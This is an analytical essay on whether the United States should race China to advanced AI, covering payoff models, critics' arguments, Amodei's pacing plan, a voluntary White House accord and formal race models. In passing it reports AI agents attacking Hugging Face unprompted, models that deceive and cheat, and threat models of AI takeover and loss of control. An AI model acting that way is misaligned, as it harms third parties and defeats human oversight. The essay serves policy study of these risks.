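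Whether such an agreement could hold depends on which game the two countries are playing. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and both end up worse off than if neither had. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers to hold off if it expects the other to, and races only because it fears the other will. Katzke and Futerman think the AI race is a trust dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think racers see a prisoner's dilemma but underrate the catastrophic risks, so they start with that game and lower the payoff from a mutual race. The table gives the payoffs to one state.

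| Outcome | Trust dilemma | Prisoner's dilemma | Prisoner's dilemma with the added risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold off | 10 | 3 | 3 |
| It races alone | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Both race | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| It holds off alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The numbers are meant only to rank the outcomes, but they can illustrate how much trust restraint requires. Let q be the chance that the other state holds off. In the trust dilemma, holding off is worth 10q on average and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q. Holding off is better whenever q is above 1/9, or about 11%. This is why Katzke and Futerman think that inspections could be far from perfect and still work.

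The last column gives the critics less support, because making a mutual race more dangerous lowers its payoff from 2 to 1 but does not change either side's best move. Racing still beats holding off, both against a rival that races (1 against 0) and against one that does not (4 against 3). Holding off becomes rational only if racing alone is also worse than both sides holding off. For example, if the payoff from racing alone fell from 4 to 2.5, holding off would be better once q passed two-thirds.

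So the case for racing depends heavily on how good it would be to win alone. Katzke and Futerman rate it low because the lone winner still risks losing control of its AI and falling into tyranny at home. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that the winner might not be able to dominate anybody, because they doubt that AI one step better than a rival's would be decisive. It might take AI fifteen steps better, and a rival that was falling behind could steal the leader's models or sabotage its data centres before the gap grew that wide. On a five-level scale of computer security, they put AI companies at two or three, well short of what would stop a determined great power. Somebody who trusts the US government, expects alignment to work and thinks the laboratories can be secured will leave the payoff for winning alone at 4 and still favour racing.

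Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that racing may be warranted against a rival that is certain to race. Even then they are not sure, because human extinction may be much worse than domination by China. Their main answer is that the rival's choice depends partly on what America does.

Rendall and colleagues add that America might lose the race, a risk that supporters of racing tend to leave out. They name three dangers in a race: being overtaken, triggering a war and losing control of the AI. The first two are familiar from earlier arms races. If China has not yet committed to superintelligence and an American sprint provokes it to do so, America will have given up a comfortable position for a contest it might not win. In the first section's illustration, the rival's response only returned America's chance of being first to its starting level, but such a response could push that chance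 lower.

They also warn that where many actors can build a dangerous system, the least cautious may decide the outcome for everybody. This partly supports the case for racing, because if one reckless laboratory anywhere can cause a catastrophe, American restraint alone does not prevent it.

### A race that nobody wins

Tegmark argues in *The Hopium Wars: the AGI Entente Delusion* (2024) that the race to AGI is a suicide race, in which everybody loses if anybody reaches the finish, rather than an arms race, in which the winner ends up better off than the loser. He thinks this because companies are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. He says Amodei and Aschenbrenner agree that AI smarter than people could take over the world, and differ from him only in predicting that they will keep it under control. He challenges anyone who shares their confidence to publish a plan.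 If a company says it has a secret plan, he will accuse it of lying, because a company that lost the race would still want the winner to know how to control its AI.

The argument depends entirely on his being right about alignment. If he is, the payoff to racing alone is close to zero, restraint makes sense even without trust, and it hardly matters which country develops the AI. A commenter on the essay suggested that the central question was whether loss of control is a greater danger than near-permanent authoritarianism. Somebody who thinks a Chinese victory would almost certainly mean permanent tyranny might accept a fairly large risk of losing control to avoid it.

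Tegmark wants countries to move quickly on "tool AI", meaning controllable AI that helps people accomplish specific goals, and to hold back AGI until its makers can show it is safe. He would require quantitative safety standards like those for jet engines, whose failure rate must be below 0.0001% per hour. Each country would adopt such rules for its own sake, as it did for drugs and aircraft, without waiting for a treaty. This answers the objection that restraint requires trust, but it works only if governments come to see AGI as a danger to themselves. The proposal also requires a workable line between a tool and an AGI, which is hard to draw when companies sell one general-purpose model for almost everything.

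Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a race makes much of the existing safety research less valuable, even if alignment is solvable. They borrow a simple model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which things go well as long as a developer builds no system more capable than it can handle safely. Much safety research measures how close the developer is to that limit, for instance by testing models for dangerous abilities or auditing them for hidden aims. Learning that the limit is near is of little use to the developer if the race keeps it from stopping.

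Racing also reduces how much safety research gets done. The best argument for racing here is that safety researchers need advanced models, both to study and to do some of the work, so slower AI progress would slow their research too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that safety depends on how much research is done at each level of capability before the next one arrives. If racing doubles the speed of progress, researchers get half as much time with each generation of models. Their answer seems correct unless the leader also moves a larger share of its people and chips into safety.

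Aschenbrenner's plan was to use part of America's lead to make AI safe. Rendall and colleagues reply that this assumes a lot. America would have to reach superintelligence without provoking an attack, and then either intimidate China into accepting its safety rules or disarm it without unacceptable losses. It would also have to want such rules, and they find that the Trump administration has shown little concern about alignment. They quote Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who warn that officials in a race might tolerate "a double-digit risk of losing control" rather than fall behind.

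### A race with no finish line

The law professors Arbel and Tokson argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026) that AI competition has no endpoint like the Moon landing, which ended the space race, because military technology keeps improving and spreads to every country able to build it. A country could win permanently only by conquering its rival, destroying the rival's ability ever to do AI research, or threatening it with annihilation until it submitted. Arbel and Tokson think politicians who have this in mind when they talk about winning should say so openly.

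Critics of racing also think that when one side speeds up, its rival tends to speed up too. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason through a problem before answering. OpenAI revealed little about its method, but the release proved that the approach worked, and DeepSeek released a similar model, R1, four months later. By contrast, the West has kept its lead in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines for decades, because these depend on factories and skills that nobody can copy from a paper. AI research is much easier to copy, but the chips it runs on are not, so people who want a lasting lead have good reason to concentrate on export controls, as Anthropic does.

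Arbel and Tokson accept that an AI able to improve itself might be an exception, turning a small lead into a permanent one. They doubt this would happen, because technologies usually run into diminishing returns and because chips and electricity would limit the process. Whether a lead lasts depends a good deal on how AI ability grows. Suppose the leader is one year ahead and ability grows by the same amount every year, starting from zero. The leader is twice as capable as the follower after the follower's first year, but only 10% more capable after its tenth. If ability doubles every year instead, the leader stays twice as capable for as long as the doubling lasts.

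It is uncertain which of these is closer to the truth. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of self-improvement may already be visible, because coding agents now do so much AI engineering. Even with diminishing returns, the gap between the leader and its rivals would be wide at first, and a government that feared conquest would worry most about that early period. A Lowy Institute columnist allows for this, arguing that America will lose its monopoly, as it did with the atomic bomb, unless its advantage is immediately decisive.

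Katzke and Futerman assume that winning the race would be decisive, and Arbel and Tokson deny it, but both arguments count against racing. Racing for superintelligence invites attack and puts enormous power in a few hands if superintelligence is decisive, and there is much less to win if it isn't. Neither argument applies to a lead that is useful without being decisive, and Arbel and Tokson agree that an American lead of this kind is worth having. They object to treating it as a reason to stop weighing costs and benefits, as governments do for cars and power plants.

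### How talk of a race can start one

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, argues in the essay *The Most Dangerous Fiction* that the contest between America and China to dominate the world through AI began as a fiction and in important ways still is one. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the passage at length. He says that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and that the stronger versions of the story come almost entirely from the West. In The Wire China, he and Kristy Loke write that the race to AGI is real, but that American companies are racing each other and using China as an excuse.

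Belief in an AI race could create one. Arbel and Tokson think it could set off a security dilemma that begins with a mistake and then escalates, because each round of investment gives both countries more evidence that they were right to worry.

Talk of a race also weakens the people who might slow AI development. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the White House published its plan for "global dominance" in AI in the summer of 2025, during a large AI conference in Shanghai. A Chinese participant complained that this made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety measures. In America, a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz carried a warning that a Californian bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". Such lobbying raises the risk even if Beijing ignores it.

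Many of the people who say the United States and China are in an AI race profit from that story, as Ó hÉigeartaigh and Transformer stress. That is a reason to check their claims, but it doesn't make them false. China announced in 2017 that it meant to be a world leader in AI by 2030, before most of the American essays on the subject existed, and the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said that they want to build AGI. The Chinese government's own aim is harder to determine, but the reply that the race exists whatever anyone says is stronger now than it was in 2024. If talk of a race has helped to create a real one, the self-fulfilling prophecy argument still explains how the two countries got into it, which may help them get out, but it no longer shows that either can slow down because the other isn't racing.

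Chip restrictions probably provoke China more than talk does, because a Chinese planner who discounts a speech still cannot ignore the loss of the best chips. So a policy of holding China back without speeding up at home would avoid the objection about haste, but it would still be open to the objection about provocation. Both objections apply to the entente strategy that Amodei set out in 2024, because it combined chip restrictions with scaling up quickly.

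### If alignment proves easy

Lastly, supporters of racing can reply that if AI simply does what its owners want, who owns it matters most. In the first section's breakdown by type of risk, loss of control accounted for 0.06 of the risk under either state. Without it, the total falls from 0.10 to 0.04 under the favoured state and from 0.20 to 0.14 under its rival. The gap is still 0.10, so a ten-point rise in the favoured state's chance of being first still justifies adding at most 0.01 to the risk. But haste would now add less risk. The illustration assumed that it added 0.02, and if most of that came from rushed work on control, it might now add less than 0.01, in which case speeding up would lower the total risk.

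If alignment proves easy, Tegmark's argument that the race is a suicide race therefore fails, as do the claims that racing makes AI harder to control and safety research less useful. The risk of war would remain, because a rival has at least as much to fear from a superintelligence that obeys the US government as from one that obeys nobody. The difficulty of alignment also does not affect the arguments that knowledge leaks, that the race has no finish line, that America might be overtaken and that talk of a race is self-fulfilling.

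The argument about domestic tyranny gets stronger if AI reliably does as it is told, because such an AI is an ideal tool for a coup. In the illustration, the risk of lasting tyranny under the favoured state was only 0.01. If obedient AI raised that to 0.05 and the rival's figure stayed the same, the gap would shrink to 0.06 and the largest acceptable increase in risk from haste would fall to 0.006. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum similarly observe that learning that an AI takeover is unrealistic might make catastrophic misuse more likely.

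They list five catastrophes, each of which could kill at least 100 million people or do comparable harm, and only one is a takeover by misaligned AI. Somebody could misuse an AI that works perfectly, or a country could start a war to stop its rival from getting one. AI could disrupt so many parts of society in quick succession that they break down together. Or people could hand over power to AI bit by bit, each time by choice, because anyone who kept humans in charge would fall behind. Preventing these last four takes laws, treaties and changes of habit, and faster AI research does not shorten the time lawmakers need to deliberate. Racing also contributes directly to the gradual handover, because competition pushes people to give up control, and it would push Americans to do so even if America were winning.

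## The case for keeping the lead and slowing down

Some people accept much of the case against racing but still want America to stay ahead. They think a lead is worth having only if the leader slows down and uses the time to make AI safer. Aschenbrenner proposed an early version of this idea, in which America would give up part of its lead, but he expected the delay to be needed at some critical moment in the future. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that it was time to slow down.

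### Amodei's plan

As recently as January, Amodei had called substantially slowing the technology untenable, but he now wanted a slowdown for two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was getting better at building its successors, and he feared that its progress could outpace people's ability to understand and control it. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

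His remedy is pacing: deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development. Companies would go on training models but would take long enough over each one to make it safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had. He proposes three steps:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as the research organisation METR, the kind of access that employees have. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help to assess how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Anthropic committed itself to this step without waiting for anyone else.
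2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult, so governments would have to help.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as that is possible, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers. Current models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can now study these behaviours directly. He believes that if slowing down gained even an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability, and developers spent it on alignment, they could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. This judgement assumes that alignment research is short of time rather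 than ideas, but it fits Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's point that safety depends on how much research gets done at each level of capability.

His competitors responded quickly. Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, reports that Elon Musk posted "Dario is right" and that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told employees the company was considering slowing down.

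Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) outlines a possible law. Companies would have to assess risks, undergo testing and audits, and accept embedded evaluators. The law would also regulate the pace of frontier AI development and set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI largely by itself. Amodei still rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable.

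Part 2 also explains Anthropic's strategy, which he calls the "Race to the Top". The idea is that a careful company that also succeeds commercially can get its competitors to copy it. He rejects the common reading that Anthropic is rushing to build safe AI before others can build unsafe AI. As an example of the strategy, he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices won them over, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This is an anecdote from an interested party, though the mechanism is plausible. He admits that the strategy works best for the leading company and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field.

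Amodei's denial covers competition between companies. He still holds something close to the view he disowns when it comes to authoritarian states, since he insists that democracies must not let them build AI first. His admission matters for countries too. If the leading American company's progress speeds up its American competitors, and Chinese companies learn from all of them, then some of the work that creates the lead also uses up the time the lead was meant to provide.

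### How much delay a lead can buy

Amodei says that if America slows down by itself, the slowdown is "limited by the lead" it has over authoritarian regimes, chiefly China's (quoted in Shultz 2026, *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*). If America slowed by more than that, Chinese projects that had not slowed would pull ahead. With a seven-month lead, America could delay by at most seven months, or by four if it insisted on staying three months ahead.

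This is well short of the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for. The lead may soon grow to nine months, but that would still be too short. Under his own rule, the extra time is possible only if America's lead reaches 12 to 24 months, as it does in Anthropic's good scenario for 2028, or if China also slows down. The plan to slow down therefore comes with chip controls, a crackdown on distillation and better security at AI companies.

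The affordable delay also depends on what China does in the meantime. Suppose both countries normally advance at the same speed, and call that speed 1. If the lead is L months, the rival moves at speed v and the leader slows to speed s, they draw level after L / (v − s) months. By then the leader has gained L(1 − s) / (v − s) months of extra time, meaning that it has reached its current level of capability that much later than it otherwise would have. For a lead of seven months, this gives:

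| Rival's speed during the slowdown | Extra months if the leader stops completely | Extra months if the leader goes at half speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 (it depends on copying the leader) | 9.3 | 14 |
| 1 (it carries on as before) | 7 | 7 |
| 1.25 (it speeds up) | 5.6 | 4.7 |

If China carries on as before, America gets seven months whether it stops dead or slows gently. If China speeds up, America gets less, and a gentle slowdown does worse than a sharp one because China's extra speed has longer to take effect. If Chinese companies lose speed because they have fewer new American models to copy, a gentle slowdown is much better and gains twice the length of the original lead. (Formal models let each side's speed depend on the other's; here both are fixed.)

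One of Amodei's reasons for slowing down, that AI can speed up its own development, also suggests that America could slow down without losing its lead. Suppose AI-assisted research has doubled the speed of American progress but not yet of Chinese progress. America could then return to its old speed and keep its current lead, though the lead would stop growing. Progress that would have taken six months would take a year, so America would gain six months for every year it did this. A speed limit on self-improvement might work this way until Chinese companies automated their research too.

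All these calculations treat the lead as a single known number. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, objects that a country can be ahead in AI models but behind in robotics, manufacturing or putting AI to use. He agrees with Amodei that America cannot just stop while China continues, but he wants democracies to have enough capability to deter attacks and defend themselves, which may not require a lead. If parity is enough, America can slow down until China catches up. Amodei fears that a China in front could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Bauschard answers that a country with a better model still needs minerals, factories and trained units to build and use drones.

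He also warns that an overwhelming American lead could make China think it is running out of time to act. If so, a lead long enough to allow two years of caution is also more likely to provoke an attack during that time.

### What safety rules cost

Deliberately slowing down would use up more of a lead than modest safety rules would. In 2025 the blogger Scott Alexander estimated the effect of such rules in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. He started from an American advantage of about ten to one in compute, which he took to be worth one to two years. The main safety bills of the time asked the biggest companies to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers, and test whether their models could hack critical infrastructure or create biological weapons. He put the cost of such testing at perhaps $25 million, against at least $25 billion to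 train a model like GPT-6. People at AI companies told him that most of the burden would come from complexity, staff and delay, and suggested a total of 1% of training costs. He allowed another 1% for the next round of rules, such as outside audits and chips that reveal their location. By his estimate, America could then train a model about 9.8 times as big as China's best, instead of ten times as big.

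If every tenfold advantage in compute is worth the same number of months, a drop in the American advantage from 10 to 1 to 9.8 to 1 shortens the lead by about 0.9%, or three to six days on Alexander's figure of one to two years. He cites a calculation by the think tank Institute for Progress that allowing chip sales to China would reduce the advantage to about 2 to 1. On the same assumption, that would shorten the lead by 70%. He finds it odd that some of the loudest opponents of safety rules, including the White House adviser David Sacks, have also worked against chip controls.

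Alexander seems to overstate America's lead when he converts its compute advantage into time, since the measured lead has averaged only seven months. Anthropic also treats the democracies' lead in compute separately from their position in model intelligence. Copying and theft probably explain much of why the lead in models is smaller than the lead in compute would suggest. But the shorter lead does little to weaken his conclusion, because 0.9% of seven months is only about two days.

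He may also have underestimated the costs. He considers the possibility of ten rules that each add 10% to the cost of training. Together they would double that cost and halve the compute advantage to five to one. This would shorten the lead by 30%, or about two months out of seven, which is a serious loss but still leaves America ahead.

A bigger problem is that added spending doesn't measure lost time. A rule that adds 1% to a company's budget might also hold up a model for a month while evaluators finish their work, and the company can't necessarily make up that month by buying more chips. Alexander's figure does include some delay, but only for rules about disclosure and testing. California, New York and Illinois now have laws of roughly this kind, covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes. A speed limit, by contrast,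 is meant to cause delay. Alexander makes a convincing case that ordinary safety rules hardly affect the race, but his estimate is little help in judging how much a deliberate slowdown would reduce a lead.

He points out that some rules might lengthen the lead. A company that has to protect its models from unauthorised copying also protects them from Chinese spies, and chips that report their location are harder to smuggle. Small rules now might prevent a disaster that would frighten the government into imposing much harsher ones.

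### One allied project

American companies that are racing one another cannot easily give up part of their lead over China to be more careful. Amodei's second step is meant to solve this by agreement. A bolder solution is for the United States and its allies to pool their chips, researchers and safety work in a single project, so that China is their only competitor.

Under the coalition of democracies that Amodei proposed earlier in 2026, members would share a supply chain, but their companies would still compete rather than work on a joint project. The technology news site The Decoder saw "Cold War logic" in his plan to wall democracies off from autocracies, and a joint project could face the same criticism.

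The managers of a joint project could take an extra six months on a model without losing customers to a competitor. As members, allied governments could demand a vote on how much testing is enough, which they don't have as customers. But pooling could also make AI arrive sooner. Putting two equal stocks of chips into one training run is worth roughly four to seven months of progress by Alexander's conversion, so the members would need to agree on a speed limit before they combined anything. A joint project would also put the world's most powerful AI under one management, which increases the danger of a domestic takeover. One law for several competing companies seems to offer much of the same benefit with less of that danger, if somebody enforces it.

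### The White House Accord

The closest the United States has come to such common rules is a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of six American companies signed on 29 September 2026. The company signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

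Under the accord, each company that trains and deploys frontier models should have four layers of control. The first monitors what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and use, and covers cyber, biological and chemical risks. An internal team then checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the other three layers and ensures that the company deals with the problems. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

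Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, notes that the White House announced no way of enforcing the accord. The accord also names no auditors, according to Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026). It resembles the first of Amodei's steps, but none of its four layers limits the speed of development, so a company could comply fully without slowing down. In August, according to The Patriot Post's *AI* (2026), Zuckerberg had argued that delaying American models "even by a month" could add significant risk to American leadership, and he could sign the accord without contradicting that view.

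Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the accord's terms as press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves. Amodei and Zuckerberg both called it only "a start", while Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls self-regulation a positive step in many ways but finds that it leaves other questions open. Duball quotes Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, who thinks that reducing the risk requires legal liability, regulation and a change in the race itself.

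### Objections from both sides

People who want to race object that America would have to hold back before knowing whether China would do the same. The Patriot Post, a conservative American site, makes this argument while granting that Amodei's warning may be right. It doubts that chip controls and tighter security would keep China from catching up. An agreement would also be hard to check because an AI system, unlike a nuclear warhead, can serve both peaceful and military purposes. Amodei partly agrees, since he would accept only an international deal that was highly verifiable, or so narrow that cheating would not be catastrophic.

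This is a good argument against relying on a treaty, but a weaker one against slowing down only as much as a lead allows. America can do that without trusting China, because it can speed up again if China starts to catch up. The danger is that America notices too late. Chinese companies may have models they have not released, and an American government that overestimated its lead by three months could delay for longer than its real lead allowed.

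Leavy, who called the plan a gift to China, is especially worried about American models that anyone can download. Amodei wants developers to be able to withdraw a model if something goes wrong, which they cannot do once people have downloaded it. Losing such models would weaken American influence, but for people worried about misuse, the ability to withdraw a dangerous model is a major reason to support the plan.

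Other critics favor slowing down but don't want an AI company to be in charge of it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) believes that Amodei is sincere but notices that all his proposals benefit Anthropic, and expects the company to revise them whenever they get in its way. He also rejects Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Bank supervisors have power because the government put them there and can impose heavy fines. Evaluators at Anthropic would either earn salaries like those of its staff, paid for by the company's investors, or earn a fifth as much and eventually apply for a job there. Karpf thinks the result would resemble the relationship between Enron and Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before Enron collapsed.

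Amodei has a partial answer. From the beginning, he asked governments to require evaluators at other frontier companies, and Part 2, published two months after Karpf's article, proposes a law with speed limits that would also bind Anthropic. But until a legislature passes such a law, Anthropic decides how much to slow down, and it has investors to satisfy. Karpf may also be right to suspect that the rules would suit Anthropic, although rules that favour one company can still make everybody safer.

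Shultz approves of the evaluators but thinks the founder of a technology company should not recommend a policy towards China, especially one that inflames relations with the country America most needs to work with on safety. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) would take the decision away from both companies and governments and give it to a citizens' assembly that reflected the diversity of humanity. Its members would not be protecting shares or trying to beat a rival state. They would still need governments, including China's, to enforce their decisions.

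People who favor racing, people who oppose it and people who favor keeping a lead while slowing down disagree about whether a lead improves safety, and whether the United States and its allies would handle one more carefully than China would. They also disagree about whether China would respond by speeding up, slowing down or negotiating, and whether any of this justifies building more powerful AI.

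## What models of technology races say about leads and safety

Whether a lead makes AI safer depends partly on how developers respond to one another. Game theorists study this with simplified mathematical models in which a few developers choose how fast or how carefully to work, knowing that their rivals are choosing too. These models can show the conditions under which a longer lead makes the leader more careful, but they can't show how dangerous AI is, because their builders have to assume that.

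### How a lead can buy safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out the model that most later ones start from. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds AI first. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e. Here e stands for enmity, which ranges from 0, when the team doesn't care who wins, to 1, when it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

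Suppose there are two teams, both know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by a gap of Δ. If nobody could overtake it, the leader would choose complete safety. But the more precautions it takes, the easier it is for the follower to win by taking fewer. Against a leader at safety s, the follower has to drop just below s − Δ to win, and its AI would then work with a probability of about s − Δ. Winning is therefore worth s − Δ to the follower. If it lets the leader win instead, the leader's AI works with probability s, and the follower values that at s(1 − e). It has no reason to overtake as long as

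s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ

Subtracting s from both sides gives −se ≥ −Δ, or s ≤ Δ/e. Safety cannot exceed 1, so the safest level the leader can choose without losing is

s = min(1, Δ/e)

Armstrong and colleagues give the same result. They imagine the teams cutting safety in small steps in response to each other and stopping at this point.

If the gap Δ is 0.2 and e is 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. To win, the follower would have to cut its own safety to 0.2. Winning would then be worth 0.2 to it, the same as letting the leader win (0.4 × 0.5), so it gains nothing by overtaking. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6 instead, the follower would get 0.4 by winning and only 0.3 by losing, so it would overtake. With the same gap and e = 1, the leader's safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%.

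The formula does not include the leader's character. Both teams have the same enmity in the paper's model, but the derivation uses only the follower's, because the follower decides whether to cut corners. If a hostile rival is close behind, even a leader that cares deeply about safety has to choose between taking risks and losing.

This matters for the argument that the favoured state should speed up. Suppose speeding up lengthens its lead from 0.2 to 0.3. If enmity, e, stays at 0.5, safety rises from 0.4 to 0.6. But if the push alarms the rival and raises e to 0.75, safety stays at 0.4, and if e rises to 1, safety falls to 0.3. Raising the lead and the enmity in the same proportion leaves safety unchanged, while halving the enmity raises safety as much as doubling the lead. Offers to share the benefits of AI would lower e if the rival believed them, and talk of crushing the rival presumably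 raises it.

In the model, Amodei's rule that a slowdown can be no longer than the lead fits a rival that would forgo all precautions to avoid losing. Capability and safety are on the same scale, so if complete precautions would take 35 months, a seven-month lead is a gap of 0.2. With e = 1, the leader can spend seven months on precautions, which matches the rule. With e = 0.5, it can spend 14 months, because a less desperate follower spends seven months on precautions too.

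Armstrong and colleagues also find that having more teams usually increases the danger, and they recommend encouraging groups to merge. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety, and finds that splitting the same total among more firms shifts resources towards speed. This supports pooling American and allied work. But the paper also finds that above a certain market size, firms race even though building AGI has a negative expected value for them.

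### Whether rivals should know how far ahead they are

One might expect a race to be safer if everyone knew where everyone else stood. Armstrong and colleagues found that it is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. They draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. A large μ means that skill tends to decide the race, and a small μ means that a team can gain a lot by skimping on safety. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

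| What each team knows | High enmity, skill decisive (e = 1, μ = 2) | Moderate enmity, skimping decisive (e = 0.5, μ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 0% | 50% |
| Only its own | 33% | 78% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows only its own capability takes big risks if it is weak, because it expects to be behind. When everyone's capability is public, the leader takes big risks if the next team is close. The paper's abstract states without qualification that more information means more danger, but in the last column, telling the teams about each other is safer than leaving each to guess.

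*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models states that are deploying a dangerous military technology. Races in the model are usually more dangerous when they are more decisive, meaning that a small lead in performance greatly raises the chance of victory. When capabilities are revealed, states that discover they are far apart compete less, but states that discover they are close have the same reason to cut corners as Armstrong's leader with a rival just behind it. In a summary of their work, Emery-Xu and colleagues add that public knowledge of capabilities can prevent dangerous races that start because a state wrongly believes it is behind.

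Publishing the size of the American lead might calm the race if the lead is long and intensify it if the lead is short. Whether seven months is long or short depends on how much precautions slow development, which nobody knows.

### When pacing holds

In *Racing to the Precipice*, each team chooses once, but real companies watch each other and change their plans. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, published in September 2026 shortly after Amodei proposed pacing, models firms that can do this. It examines when profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government making them.

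In the model, two firms each choose a speed, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), and can change it at any time. A safety threshold, which stands for the state of alignment research or society's preparedness, advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no risk while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. While that firm is above it, a disaster could end both firms' profits for good. A firm's own progress makes its profits grow at rate α, and its rival's progress makes them shrink at rate β. The model assumes α is larger than β, so both firms' profits grow if they advance together.

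The simplest version has a constant risk of λ a year whenever the frontier is above the threshold. Suppose both firms start at the threshold.

1. If both pace, capability grows at speed g and profits grow at g(α − β) a year, with no risk.
2. If both race, profits grow at α − β a year, but the firms may lose everything. A constant risk of λ a year reduces the value of future profits as much as if they grew λ a year more slowly, so the effective growth rate is α − β − λ.
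3. Pacing is at least as good when g(α − β) ≥ α − β − λ, which rearranges to λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

If g = 0.5 and α − β = 0.2, racing makes profits grow by 20% a year and pacing by 10%, so pacing is worthwhile only if the risk of disaster is at least 10% a year. Below this cut-off, no equilibrium in which choices depend only on the current state of the race keeps both firms pacing for good. A firm that races alone does at least as well as if both raced, so neither would keep pacing when that is worth less to it than both racing. The cut-off is high enough that with a risk of 9% a year both firms would race, despite a 59% chance of disaster within ten years.

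Racing can continue above the cut-off, because a firm gives up more by slowing down alone than by slowing down together with its rival. It loses (1 − g)α of profit growth when it drops from speed 1 to speed g, while its rival's progress keeps reducing its profits. In return, it avoids a risk of λ, at least until the rival catches up. Slowing down against a rival that always races is therefore worthwhile only if λ is above (1 − g)α. If α = 0.3 and β = 0.1, which keeps the difference at 0.2, this second cut-off is 15% a year.

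| Risk above the threshold | What the firms do |
|---|---|
| Below 10% a year | They race |
| 10% to 15% a year | They pace if each expects the other to, and race if each expects the other to |
| Above 15% a year | Pacing is stable, and racing at all times is not |

Faster safety research lowers both cut-offs, because firms that pace give up less growth. At g = 0.75, the cut-offs would be 5% and 7.5%.

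A firm that is ahead faces a different choice, because its rival will race until it catches up. The leader can race some distance past the threshold and then pause until either safety research or its rival catches up. Otherwise, it can race forever. It pauses only if the threshold is close enough. If safety research is far behind, the leader would lose too much growth by waiting, and models already above the threshold would remain dangerous during the pause.

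The leader therefore gives up its lead by pausing. It accepts this because it expects both firms to pace once they are level, which is safe and profitable. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader on the threshold slows down and lets its rival catch up if the rival will then pace too. If the rival will race regardless, the same leader gets 0.3448 per unit of its current profits by racing at once and 0.3396 by slowing down until the rival catches up, so it races. The lead and the danger are the same in both cases, so a country that plans to use its lead for caution needs to consider what its rival will do after catching up, as well as how many months ahead it is.

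### Hidden capabilities

Companies use new models internally before they release them, so a rival may not notice at once that a company has stopped pacing. Fudenberg and Koh represent this as a lag, L, between building a model and deploying it. A company can race secretly for that long and gain a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival responds. With g = 0.5 and a lag of six months, the lead would equal three months of progress at racing speed, and the company would keep it even if the rival then raced too.

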